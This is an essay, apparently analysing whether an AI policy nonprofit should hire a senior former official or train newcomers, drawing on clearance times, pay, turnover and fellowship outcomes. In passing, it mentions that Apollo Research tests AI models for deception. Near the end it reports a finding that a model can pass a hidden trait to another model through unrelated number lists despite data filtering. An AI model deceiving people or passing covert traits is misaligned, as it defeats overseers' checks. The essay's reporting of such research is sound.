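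Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the comparison to all 1,016 graded programmes and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored 9 to 13 points lower than those run by other appointees. Only 16 managers had such a background, so a few bad ones could account for much of the gap.

The grades may also be unreliable. Gallo and Lewis report a survey in which only about 18% of career executives involved in the process thought the grades generally or almost always reflected real differences between programmes, while about 37% thought they rarely or never did. Gallo and Lewis still found the gap between types of manager when they looked only at agencies whose executives trusted the grades more. But even a reliable management grade would miss much of what political appointees are hired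 to do, such as winning money for an agency or keeping the president's attention. For a small AI office in a hostile budget round, that work might matter more than good planning documents.

### Authority and eligibility for senior posts

No study here isolates the effect of a title on people who don't know its holder. The closest evidence is the price differences in Bertrand and colleagues' data. Clients paid about 20% more for a lobbying team made up entirely of people with White House experience, and about 12% more for one made up of former members of Congress. Former aides earned no such premium once other characteristics were taken into account. These results are equally consistent with rank commanding attention and with White House alumni knowing more important people.

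A clearer advantage of senior people is that they are eligible for senior posts. In Lewis's data on the people who ran federal bureaus in the early 2000s, 71% of the career managers had worked in the bureau before and 91% had public management experience. Of the Senate-confirmed chiefs, only 25% had worked in the bureau, but 77% had managed in the public sector and 46% in the private sector. A newcomer has none of this experience and would need years of work to get it. A senior outsider can go straight into such a post if a president wants her there.

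That condition is demanding. According to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026), President Trump's first two senior figures on AI, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors, and Jay Clayton, who now leads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, was already director of national intelligence. Long service in the Commerce Department would not obviously have led to any of these appointments. The official's chance of a senior post may therefore be good under one president and close to zero under the next, and an employer that counts on it is partly relying on an election result.

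### What a security clearance is worth

More of American AI policy now passes through national security agencies. An executive order of June 2026 assigned AI tasks to the Treasury, the director of the National Security Agency and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Some people who shape these decisions will therefore need to see classified material, which gives a senior official an advantage over trainees, though a smaller one than it might seem.

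A newcomer can't apply for a security clearance on their own. As USFCR, a contracting consultancy, explains in *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a federal agency or approved contractor has to sponsor the application, for a job that requires it. A small policy nonprofit is normally neither, so it can't get its trainees cleared before a government job comes up. Their wait for clearance starts only once an agency or contractor wants them.

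Published figures for how long a security clearance takes vary. The latest for employees of defence contractors, reported in 2026 by the news and recruitment site ClearanceJobs, are 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, when officials decide whether to trust the applicant. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave lower figures in March, but those covered only the fastest 90% of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* cites official reports for the whole government that put a Top Secret clearance at 205 days and give two different figures, 104 and 92 days, for Secret clearances in the same quarter.

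| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases (latest) | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90% (late 2025) | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, whole process (late 2025) | 205 days | 92 or 104 days |
| Investigation stage only, fastest 90% (early 2026) | 57 days | 44 days |
| Government target, whole process | 75 days | 40 days |

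The investigation times come from the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, published by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The government-wide averages are lower partly because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs notes in *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). These numbers are probably not accurate to the day. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a December 2025 government audit that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20%.

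If the official can start at once, and a newcomer's ramp-up time differs only by the eight-month wait for a Top Secret clearance, the bar for hiring the official falls from 3 to 2.4 at T = 3, and to 1.9 at T = 1.5. This advantage is substantial, but it applies only to jobs that need the clearance from the first day. About 80% of workers undergoing vetting can start on a preliminary decision, before the process is complete, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. That estimate rests on partial data and includes many people whose jobs involve no secrets.

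The official's clearance involves both eligibility and access. Eligibility is the government's judgement that it can trust her with secrets, and access is permission to see particular secrets for a particular job. When she leaves the job, she loses access but can remain eligible for a while. The council's count of eligible people in the Department of War (formerly Defense) includes some who have left. Moving someone who is currently vetted to a new organisation within that department takes up to two days, so an official who goes straight from one office there to another keeps nearly all of her head start. If she first spends a few years at the nonprofit, where she has no access to classified material and probably no sponsor, she may lose much of it.

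### When the contact leaves

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call a staffer's political connections a "perishable asset". Lobbyists lost 24% at once when a single senator left office. At the 10% annual decline in the earlier example, an official would take about two and a half years to lose that much. Elections can also raise the value of a network. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists linked to a party earn more when that party is in power.

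Officials can also lose their posts between elections, as happened at the US government's AI testing centre. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had no permanent head, Fortune (2025) reported. The Trump administration reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days.

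His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, the kind of background that advocates of senior hiring value. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that he was resigning after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* called this the centre's second change of leadership in three months. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

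A nonprofit that hired someone in March because she was close to the incoming director would have had a valuable contact for less than a week. One that hired a friend of Fall's would have had a contact for about three months, less than the six-month ramp-up assumed for the official. Even a lasting friendship with the director might have been of limited use. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, and in June Senator Budd wrote in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that it had orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. That month's executive order had also spread the work over several other agencies, which makes a contact at the centre less useful.

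The next presidential transition is a more predictable test. If two-thirds of what matters comes after January 2029, the official has to be twice as productive as a trainee. If the transition also cuts her output by 24%, she has to be 2.4 times as productive before it. The 24% figure is for one senator, though, and may not apply to a whole network. If her own party wins, her contacts may return to government, and the productivity she needs would fall instead.

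An official's contacts among career staff are less impressive than a cabinet secretary, but more of them will probably still be in their jobs in three years. Career managers in Lewis's data had run their bureaus for 38 months on average, against 17 to 20 months for appointees, and many had worked in the bureau for years before that. When Fall left, the Commerce Department told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting director. Someone who knew Raman through the parent agency would have had a useful contact at the centre without having met either of the directors who had left.

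## How scarce and how expensive are senior people?

Someone who knows the career staff in the right office may well be worth her salary, but the nonprofit has to find her first, and other employers will want her too. The comparison so far has assumed, as a guess, that a senior hire costs three times as much as a new entrant. How much she must accomplish to justify hiring her is proportional to that ratio.

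### What employers say they lack

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs fellowships for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main problem they described was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise. Each can guide only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations with money to grow still turn promising people away and look for recruits who need almost no supervision. When judging candidates, they most trust recommendations from respected colleagues who have worked with them.

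The former deputy assistant secretary would do badly under that rule, because hardly anyone in AI safety has worked with her. She also lacks the seniority in AI safety itself that these employers are short of. She could teach a trainee how a bill gets through a committee, but she couldn't judge whether a test of an AI model was well designed. She would need some of a senior researcher's time while she learned the subject.

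The interviewees' comments on governance are closer to her case. They said the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this knowledge, including a sense of political timing, is hard to get from reading. An organisation could fill the gap by hiring someone like the official or by sending its trainees to work in government for a while. The interviewees recommended the second option, through placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. They were speaking to an organisation that runs placements, which may have influenced their advice.

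MATS Research calls its findings a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, most of the interviews concerned technical work, and one person conducted and analysed all of them. The governance findings come from the smallest part of the sample, and MATS gives no count of how many people mentioned government experience. The findings are good evidence that some employers lack staff with that experience, but they don't reliably show how many posts stay empty as a result.

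*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on every post and document the reviewer could find in late April 2026 from roughly the previous three years, but she found "close to zero" public information on governance hiring. The most comprehensive public post, from 2023, identified a need for researchers who could develop a research agenda, which is a different job from lobbying Congress. The only more recent data are the unpublished data on political operators.

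The reviewer had been in the field for four months and asked readers to correct her. She also warned that much of her material came from a few prolific sources, including MATS. The review and the interviews therefore rely partly on the same evidence that senior researchers are scarce.

Her list of hiring obstacles better explains why good candidates might be rare. A policy job in the United States usually means living in Washington, and a European one means living in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a clearance or a particular degree. If half of otherwise suitable people met each of four independent conditions, one in sixteen would meet them all. These conditions also shrink the pool of newcomers, but that pool is much larger to start with, and newcomers can still move or finish a law degree.

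### What a senior person costs

Senior and junior pay at AI policy nonprofits is hard to compare. American nonprofits have to list the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff in their tax filings, but not the pay of a first-year analyst. Job advertisements in Washington, D.C. have had to include a salary range since 2024, so someone could collect junior salary ranges from those. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI governance.

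The federal pay scale is public, and it is a reasonable starting point because many senior hires come from government and many trainees would otherwise go there. In Washington in 2025, a new employee with a master's degree typically started at grade 9, on about $70,000. Pay at grade 15, the top grade, went up to about $195,000, or 2.8 times as much. Senior executives, the level of a typical deputy assistant secretary, could earn up to about $226,000, or 3.2 times the starting pay.

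Newcomers with technical skills cost more. *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) reports that participants at an August 2024 roundtable said agencies sometimes hire technical people at grades 13 to 15 to compete with private employers. Grade 13 started at about $121,000, so an official on $195,000 costs only 1.6 times as much as a trainee on that starting salary.

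The table starts from rounded federal salary figures and adds assumptions about the employer's other costs. Benefits and payroll taxes add 25% for each person, and office space, software and travel add $20,000 each. The trainee takes up a tenth of a manager's time, which costs $25,000 a year. The employer finds the official through a search firm that charges $60,000, and the window lasts three years. In the last row, the official wants $400,000, based on a guess that an AI company might pay her that.

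| What the calculation includes | Official, per year | Trainee, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $200,000 | $70,000 | 2.9 |
| Plus benefits and office costs | $270,000 | $107,500 | 2.5 |
| Plus the manager's time | $270,000 | $132,500 | 2.0 |
| Plus the search fee | $290,000 | $132,500 | 2.2 |
| Same, with a $400,000 salary for the official | $540,000 | $132,500 | 4.1 |

A realistic ratio therefore ranges from about two, for someone willing to work for a government salary, to about four, for someone the nonprofit must compete with a company to hire. The assumed ratio of three is in the middle, and the Washington nonprofit's choice between one official and four trainees is at the high end. If T = 3 and a trainee takes 1.5 years longer to become useful, the bar ranges from 1.3 to 2.5 across the last two rows. Whether the official has a company offer thus matters about as much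 as a large change in timelines.

The search fee also makes the ratio depend on the window. If the window lasts 1.5 years instead of three, the $60,000 is spread over half the time, and the ratio in the fourth row rises from 2.2 to 2.3. The effect is small, but it weakens the case for the senior hire when short timelines are supposed to strengthen it. A signing bonus or the cost of moving a family to Washington would have the same effect.

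A recruit who is still in government may also lose part of the value of her pension by leaving. The federal pension pays roughly 1% of a person's average salary over her three best-paid years for each year of service. Someone who leaves after 18 years with an average of $195,000 has earned a pension of about $35,000 a year. If she leaves at 48 and starts drawing it at 62, the amount stays frozen for 14 years. With prices rising 2.5% a year, it loses about 29% of its value, or $10,000 a year in today's money. Over a twenty-year retirement she would be about $200,000 worse off, roughly a year's salary. An employer need not make up the whole loss, but the loss explains why someone might turn down a modest pay rise.

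The official in the example has left, so she has already taken that loss and has no notice to work. Former officials are cheaper and quicker to hire than serving ones, but their contacts are already going out of date.

### Who else is bidding

AI companies want many of the same senior people as AI governance organisations, and they hire quickly. Dan Driscoll, who went to law school with the vice president, stepped down as Secretary of the Army in September 2026 after 18 months in the job. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that he would join in a new role as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. Vipers, in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*, linked the appointment to the company's efforts to win government contracts and shape policy on military AI. If a nonprofit with an eight-month hiring process had started recruiting him in September,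 it would still have been interviewing him in spring 2027.

Few policy nonprofits would have offered Driscoll a job, since most have no role in selling AI to armies. Dean Ball's case is more worrying for them because his new job at OpenAI resembles think tank work. He had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In July he was due to start leading a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, which The Next Web (2026) reported would study risks from the most advanced AI, effects on jobs, and how AI companies and governments fit together.

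Companies also recruit from think tanks. Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuellar, was previously a California Supreme Court justice and led the Carnegie Endowment, a large foreign-policy think tank. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, he will manage the company's strained relations with the US government. A nonprofit that hires a senior person may therefore have to keep outbidding companies to retain her. If she leaves after a year, the search fee in the table covers one year of work instead of three, and the nonprofit must search again.

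State politics is another market for senior people. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was enlarging its policy team as states led by both parties moved to regulate AI. According to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*, the three recruits were a former chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, a Republican who had worked with the speaker of the Georgia House, and a cybersecurity specialist with more than two decades' experience. Two of them came most recently from large technology companies. OpenAI had also hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google in the spring, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). When companies hire from one another, some former officials remain available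 to other employers.

Some of the companies' government recruits do security work, so they are not competing for policy jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic has also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA, but this looks more like an attempt to gain standing in Washington. Advisory posts are usually part-time, so a nonprofit could set up a similar council without paying full salaries.

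The most systematic count of such moves comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. By August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden staff who had gone to the AI industry. The group looked for former officials at AI companies and judged seniority from their titles and the scope of their work. It defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients. Some of the 98 may have nothing to do with AI policy, and the group could easily have missed others.

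An American president fills about 4,000 political posts, so even if all 98 had been political appointees, they would be only about 2% of one administration's. The AI industry has therefore hired only a small share of former officials, but it may well have hired a much larger share of the few who worked on AI. Those are the people a nonprofit would most like to recruit, because they need the least briefing.

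Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, a newsletter from the same group, treats these hires as a way to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. If that is right, the companies are paying for access to officials, which the nonprofit also wants from its recruit. But a company that could win a large defence contract can justify a salary that no policy nonprofit could, even if both consider her contacts equally useful for changing a law.

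Money isn't always enough to fill a senior post, though. Early in Trump's second term, Anthropic spent months looking for someone to run its government relations before it got close to hiring a Republican, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. It had hired several former Biden staffers earlier that year, which had annoyed administration officials working on AI. The supply of suitable candidates for a post like this depends on who won the last election. Many former Biden officials are available because their party lost, but their contacts are less useful for now for the same reason.

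Employers can also hire people who leave an administration while it is still in power. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that one of the president's two senior technology advisers had already moved to an advisory council, the other planned to leave by the end of the month, and the National Cyber Director's head of policy was leaving too. An employer that keeps in touch with such people before they resign has a better chance of hiring them than one that advertises afterwards.

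Nonprofits may soon have more money for hiring. The same review that found so little on governance hiring predicted that a stock-market listing by Anthropic would bring more money into AI safety than the field is ready to manage. Constantin reports that Anthropic listed in November 2026. If donations follow, cost will matter less to each organisation, but the number of well-connected former officials will stay the same. Nonprofits would then compete harder for them, and part of the new money would go on higher salaries.

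### Are people scarce, or do organisations fail to take them in?

Experienced people are applying in large numbers. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had moved or were trying to move into AI safety, and to 7 leaders and recruiters in the field. Two of the professionals, one from international policy and one from government, knew groups of colleagues who were considering the same move. Recent job cuts in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had made more experienced people available.

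One organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Interviewees said recruiters spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, so reading all 670 would take about 6 to 56 hours. One hiring manager said each round usually produced at least 20 people who looked ready for the next stage. If that is typical, the difficulty in hiring comes later in the process.

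One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. Other interviewees said that organisations openly preferred leaving a post empty to hiring the wrong person.

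That preference can be reasonable, because a poor hire in a small organisation takes up everybody's time, and a careless lobbyist can turn a committee's staff against the whole cause. But the window may close during a slow search. By the formula, the chance that it is still open after eight months is 80% if T = 3 and 64% if T = 1.5. Suppose the slow process finds a good person 90% of the time. A process eight months faster would do equally well if it found a good person 72% of the time with T = 3, or 58% of the time with T = 1.5, provided that a bad hire merely achieves nothing. If bad hires do damage, the faster process has to be more accurate than that.

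By that calculation, employers with the shortest timelines should take the most risks in hiring. The interviewees saw little sign of this, and some said the field takes more risks with grants than with staff. One possible reason is that dismissing a colleague is more unpleasant than declining to renew a grant. A fixed-term contract or paid advisory work would let a nonprofit try out its first senior hire and, as with a grant, decide later whether to renew.

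A slow hiring process harms both kinds of hire. If the official and the trainees each face eight months of interviews, the delay gives the nonprofit no reason to prefer one over the other. The official gains an advantage only when someone who already knows her work makes her an offer directly. But she is more likely to give up during a long process, because she probably has other offers, while a trainee may have been trying to enter the field for a year.

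Organisations may also overlook good people. Five of the people who described how organisations screen for values mentioned questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. Three organisations admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. A former official would fail such a test on her first day but might pass it a month later, so it measures something that can be learned quickly. Employers may be using this familiarity as a stand-in for commitment to the mission, which is harder to observe.

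Some employers described their applicants less favourably. One found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Others received CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be credible, and in at least one case the applicants couldn't discuss their supposed experience on a call. An outsider who sees that a post drew hundreds of applications and is still unfilled can't tell whether the employer is too fussy or the applications are poor.

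Federal agencies seem to have a similar problem. At the roundtable that Hague and colleagues recorded, one participant argued, and many others agreed, that plenty of technologists were eager to work for the government but many gave up because hiring and onboarding took so long. Some participants added that agencies often hired people to "do AI" without a defined project, then steered them into general computing work. Several of the career-changers likewise described job advertisements that bundled together whatever tasks nobody else was doing. A nonprofit could avoid this by deciding which committee or rule its official will work on before making her an offer. The roundtable predates the second Trump administration and dealt with technical staff, so its findings apply only loosely to policy jobs.

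The interviews with career-changers have a more serious limitation. Most of those people got in touch after the interviewers published an earlier article about hiring problems in AI safety, and people who were having trouble were more likely to respond to it than people who had moved easily. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found work from those still looking, so nobody can calculate a success rate. For seven of the 18, carrying on no longer seemed sustainable, but this doesn't mean that two in five experienced applicants give up.

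The sample also covers many professions. The post that drew 670 applications was not a policy job, and we don't know how many of the applicants had ever worked in government. A nonprofit that wants to influence an export rule would need to know how many people have recently worked in the office that writes it, would accept $200,000 and are willing to move. There might be five such people, and perhaps none of them reads AI safety job advertisements.

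## How soon do new entrants become useful, and how long does their value last?

The few former officials who fit a nonprofit's needs may all turn it down, while newcomers are plentiful. The main reply to the worry that newcomers mature too late is that many people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. This reply comes from the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The commenter made an exception for high-school students, though another commenter had seen some of them do useful work in under a year.

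If the reply is right, the time argument loses most of its force. When the alternative is an official who needs six months, cutting a trainee's preparation from two years to one raises the break-even bar from 1.8 to 2.5 at T = 3, and from 1.1 to 2.1 at T = 1.5. But if a 16-year-old needs six years to finish studying, the chance that the window is still open by then is 14% at T = 3 and 2% at T = 1.5.

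### The case for training, and what it assumes

The post's argument relies on the idea that recruiting others multiplies a person's impact. Someone with a little spare time can use it to do some useful work, or to get an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of the friend's career. The second option nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact.

The phrase "the rest of a career" depends on an assumption about timelines. Suppose that persuading the friend takes six months of full-time effort, and that the friend becomes useful a year after the first conversation. To be worth the recruiter's time, the attempt needs at least a 5% chance of success if T = 10, 21% if T = 3 and 55% if T = 1.5. Six months for one friend is an extreme case, and a workshop that reaches thirty people in the same time needs only one or two successes even at the shortest of these timelines. So under short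 timelines the multiplier still holds for programmes that reach many people at once, but not for slow, individual persuasion.

The post compares training programmes with direct research and policy work, not with hiring senior people, and the writer admits to having no rigorous method even for that comparison. Its list of promising projects includes programmes for mid-career professionals and introductory workshops for policymakers. A reader could agree with the whole post and still choose to hire a senior official over training a new entrant.

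How fast people become useful also depends on the point from which you measure. The post includes nine people's accounts of entering the field, which the writer describes as partly cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He started doing AI safety research in 2022 and founded Apollo after a training programme in early 2023. It took him about seven years to go from first contact to research, but only about one more to found an organisation. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university, joined a student group at Oxford and did two fellowships, then applied for a job at the funder around graduation.

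The nonprofit's four candidates have already read a great deal about AI risk, so they are near the end of this process and could plausibly ramp up in less than a year. Somebody else has paid for their earlier years, whereas a funder that starts a new student group has to pay for all the years before its members become useful.

### What the survey can support

The post's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Coefficient Giving's team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without a list to choose from, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences.

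The writer gives three reasons for caution. The funder asked the questions itself, which may have led respondents to think of its grantees. It found some respondents through those grantees. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, before public interest in AI rose sharply.

A bigger problem is that the survey reached only people who had stayed in the field or looked likely to enter it. A student who attended a university group for two years and then joined a bank would not appear in it. The survey therefore shows that many people who entered the field give a group some of the credit, but not what share of a group's participants enter the field. It also didn't measure how quickly people became useful. The claim about people becoming useful within a year comes from the experience of whoever wrote the reply, and a grantmaker probably sees more successes than failures.

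### How many people the programmes train

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, a lot for such a small field. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the largest, runs ten-week cohorts that cover governance as well as technical research. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, so it could soon train about 360 people annually.

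The 15 to 20 governance fellowships produce far fewer people. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from two training organisations of around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 of all other kinds combined. That seems inconsistent with the review's guess of several hundred governance fellows a year, possibly because much governance training consists of policy research, which could be counted in either group. Applicants are plentiful, with thousands applying to one round of a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank. Yet the review found that at least a few governance fellowships did not fill all their places, which may mean that many applicants did not meet basic requirements.

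Adding up the fellows from each programme also counts some people twice. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships. He reports that 13 people had gone directly between the fellowships run by ERA and GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Another nine had gone between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. Someone who needs two fellowships takes longer to become useful than either programme's length suggests.

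Some fellows are already experienced. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists an Air Force veteran who co-authored the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons and represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations. If she soon gets an influential job, it will look like a success for training newcomers, though most of her advantages came from her earlier career. Her case also suggests that a short fellowship is a cheap way to brief an experienced official.

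### How much of the success do the programmes cause?

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Clay's figure for several programmes was similar, but he gives reasons not to rely on it. These figures depend heavily on what counts as working in the field. In an earlier MATS survey, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, 78% of respondents were still doing alignment research, but only 49% had a job or internship, while 29% were working independently. Independent research can mean a funded project or a gap between jobs. MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025 and warned that the 123 people who replied were heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful.

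Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it overstates what the programme achieved. A fellowship that accepts 3% of its applicants selects determined and able people, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no study of what fellows would have done without their fellowship, although Clay had publicly asked for one. The post also notes that a programme can give different placement rates on its accomplishments page and its recruitment page.

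The evidence is better for ordinary public service. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 applicants to four American fellowships that place people in government, none of them about AI. It compared how employment changed after applying for people who became fellows and for finalists who did not get a placement. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but remained significant for at least eight years after the programme began.

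So a fellowship can have a large and lasting effect, but 57% of the finalists who missed out also worked in government at some point afterwards. One of the four programmes is the Presidential Management Fellows, a two-year federal programme for people with graduate degrees. *PMF stories*, a site that campaigns for it, says about 87% of participants move on to permanent or fixed-term federal jobs. If this programme had the average effect of the four, it caused only about a third of those moves, and each extra civil servant cost nearly three times as much as if it had caused them all.

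Linos and colleagues' comparison is imperfect because organisers don't choose among finalists at random, so the fellows may have been slightly better candidates. The researchers also took people's job histories from public professional profiles, which can be missing or out of date. Losing someone from government may matter less than it seems, because the finalists who left were more likely to work in universities, consultancies and law firms, where people can also do useful work on AI policy.

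What trainees would otherwise have done matters to the nonprofit too. If each of its four trainee candidates has a 60% chance of finding another job in AI governance, hiring one adds, on average, only 40% of that person's work to the field. The official, who has never worked on AI risk, would probably have done something else. On these figures the bar at T = 3 drops from 1.8 to 0.7, which would be a much better reason to hire her than the timeline is. But if the employer who loses a trainee to the nonprofit can hire someone nearly as good, the field loses little, and the bar stays close to 1.8. 80,000 Hours argues that there is often a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates for a job, so the bar is probably somewhere between 0.7 and 1.8.

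### From fellowship to a post with authority

The clearest records of what happens to newcomers in government come from TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Its report *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows, of whom 35, or 27%, became full-time congressional staff. On a job board, TechCongress says that over two-thirds stay in the public sector. The second figure includes jobs outside Congress, so only the first measures how many fellows stayed where they had learned the procedure and made contacts.

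Fellows get surprisingly substantial jobs straight after the fellowship. Of the five who became staff at the end of 2025, one advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data centre permits. Another joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls for emerging technology. Of the other three, one became a technical policy adviser to a Senate committee and two became legislative assistants to members of the House.

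In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), the fellowship's founder, Travis Moore, claims that a fellow might be advising the Speaker of the House six weeks into the programme. He also says that one of the first fellows, whose class started in early 2016, had become a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, reaching the same rank as the official in the Washington example within five years. However, Moore was describing his best cases, and the first class required at least six years of professional experience, so reaching that rank probably took at least eleven years of work in all, which is still faster than the official's eighteen.

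Moore thought fellows with two to five years' experience had just as much impact in Congress as more experienced fellows. They had the same training and worked for equally senior politicians. He was recruiting for the junior programme at the time. Khan (2026) writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many fellows of both kinds arrive without any government experience.

The main programme for AI specifically is the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports over 100 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge judged it too early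 to be confident about the effect on their careers. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* gives retention rates of only 16% to 20% for three other programmes, which brought technologists into government. A surprising number of their former fellows had left no public trace online within a year.

### What a trainee can do, year by year

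A newcomer who knows the subject can write a useful brief within months. This is especially true of technical work. For example, fellows on Anthropic's research programme showed that one AI model can pass a trait, such as a preference for owls, to another through unrelated lists of numbers, and that filtering the data does not prevent it. A memo explaining this would be worth reading for anyone drafting a rule that relies on companies filtering their training data, even if a newcomer wrote the memo.

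During a first year in Congress, TechCongress fellows write letters and memoranda, do research, staff hearings and meetings, and report to a senior member of the office. Some of this work has consequences, and according to TechCongress' *Our impact*, fellows helped organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and helped draft a House report on technology monopolies. By the second or third year, some have their own portfolio. It takes longer to become able to run an office, and longer still to negotiate a treaty or run an agency, because other people have to trust the person's judgement, and that trust mostly comes from seeing earlier decisions turn out well.

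The timings in this table are rough estimates based on these careers. The last three columns give the chance that the window is still open when the trainee reaches that stage.

| Time since training began | Work within reach | T = 1.5 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Briefs and technical memos | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 year | Staffing hearings, drafting under supervision | 51% | 72% | 90% |
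| 2 years | Own portfolio in a congressional office | 26% | 51% | 82% |
| 5 years | Running a small policy office | 4% | 19% | 61% |
| 10 years | Running an agency, leading negotiations | under 1% | 4% | 37% |

The claim that people become useful within a year is therefore compatible with Leong's five-year lag, since the two can refer to different kinds of work. Even at T = 1.5, a trainee could be ready in time if the nonprofit needs someone to explain to committee staff how companies test models, but only the official has much chance of getting a reluctant chair to schedule a vote.

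How soon a trainee becomes useful also depends on the employer. A fellow in a senator's office drafts letters that go out under the senator's name, and so has some authority from the first week. The same person at a small nonprofit has to persuade a stranger on the senator's staff to read a memo. Almost all the evidence of newcomers doing important work quickly comes from inside government. This suggests that the nonprofit should help its four candidates get placements in Congress instead of employing them, but then they would be working for the senator. TechCongress avoids applicants with narrow policy agendas and takes no positions itself, so it would be a poor way to get one organisation's proposal into law.

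Trainees are worth more in the long run. On Linos and colleagues' figures, someone who starts a fellowship now is still more likely to be in government in 2034 than a similar person who just missed out. At T = 10, there is a 45% chance that the window is still open then. But programme organisers know little about how well those later years go. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that organisers can easily count placements, but someone counted as a success may end up in an unsuitable job or burn out quickly.

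### Does AI reduce the value of junior work?

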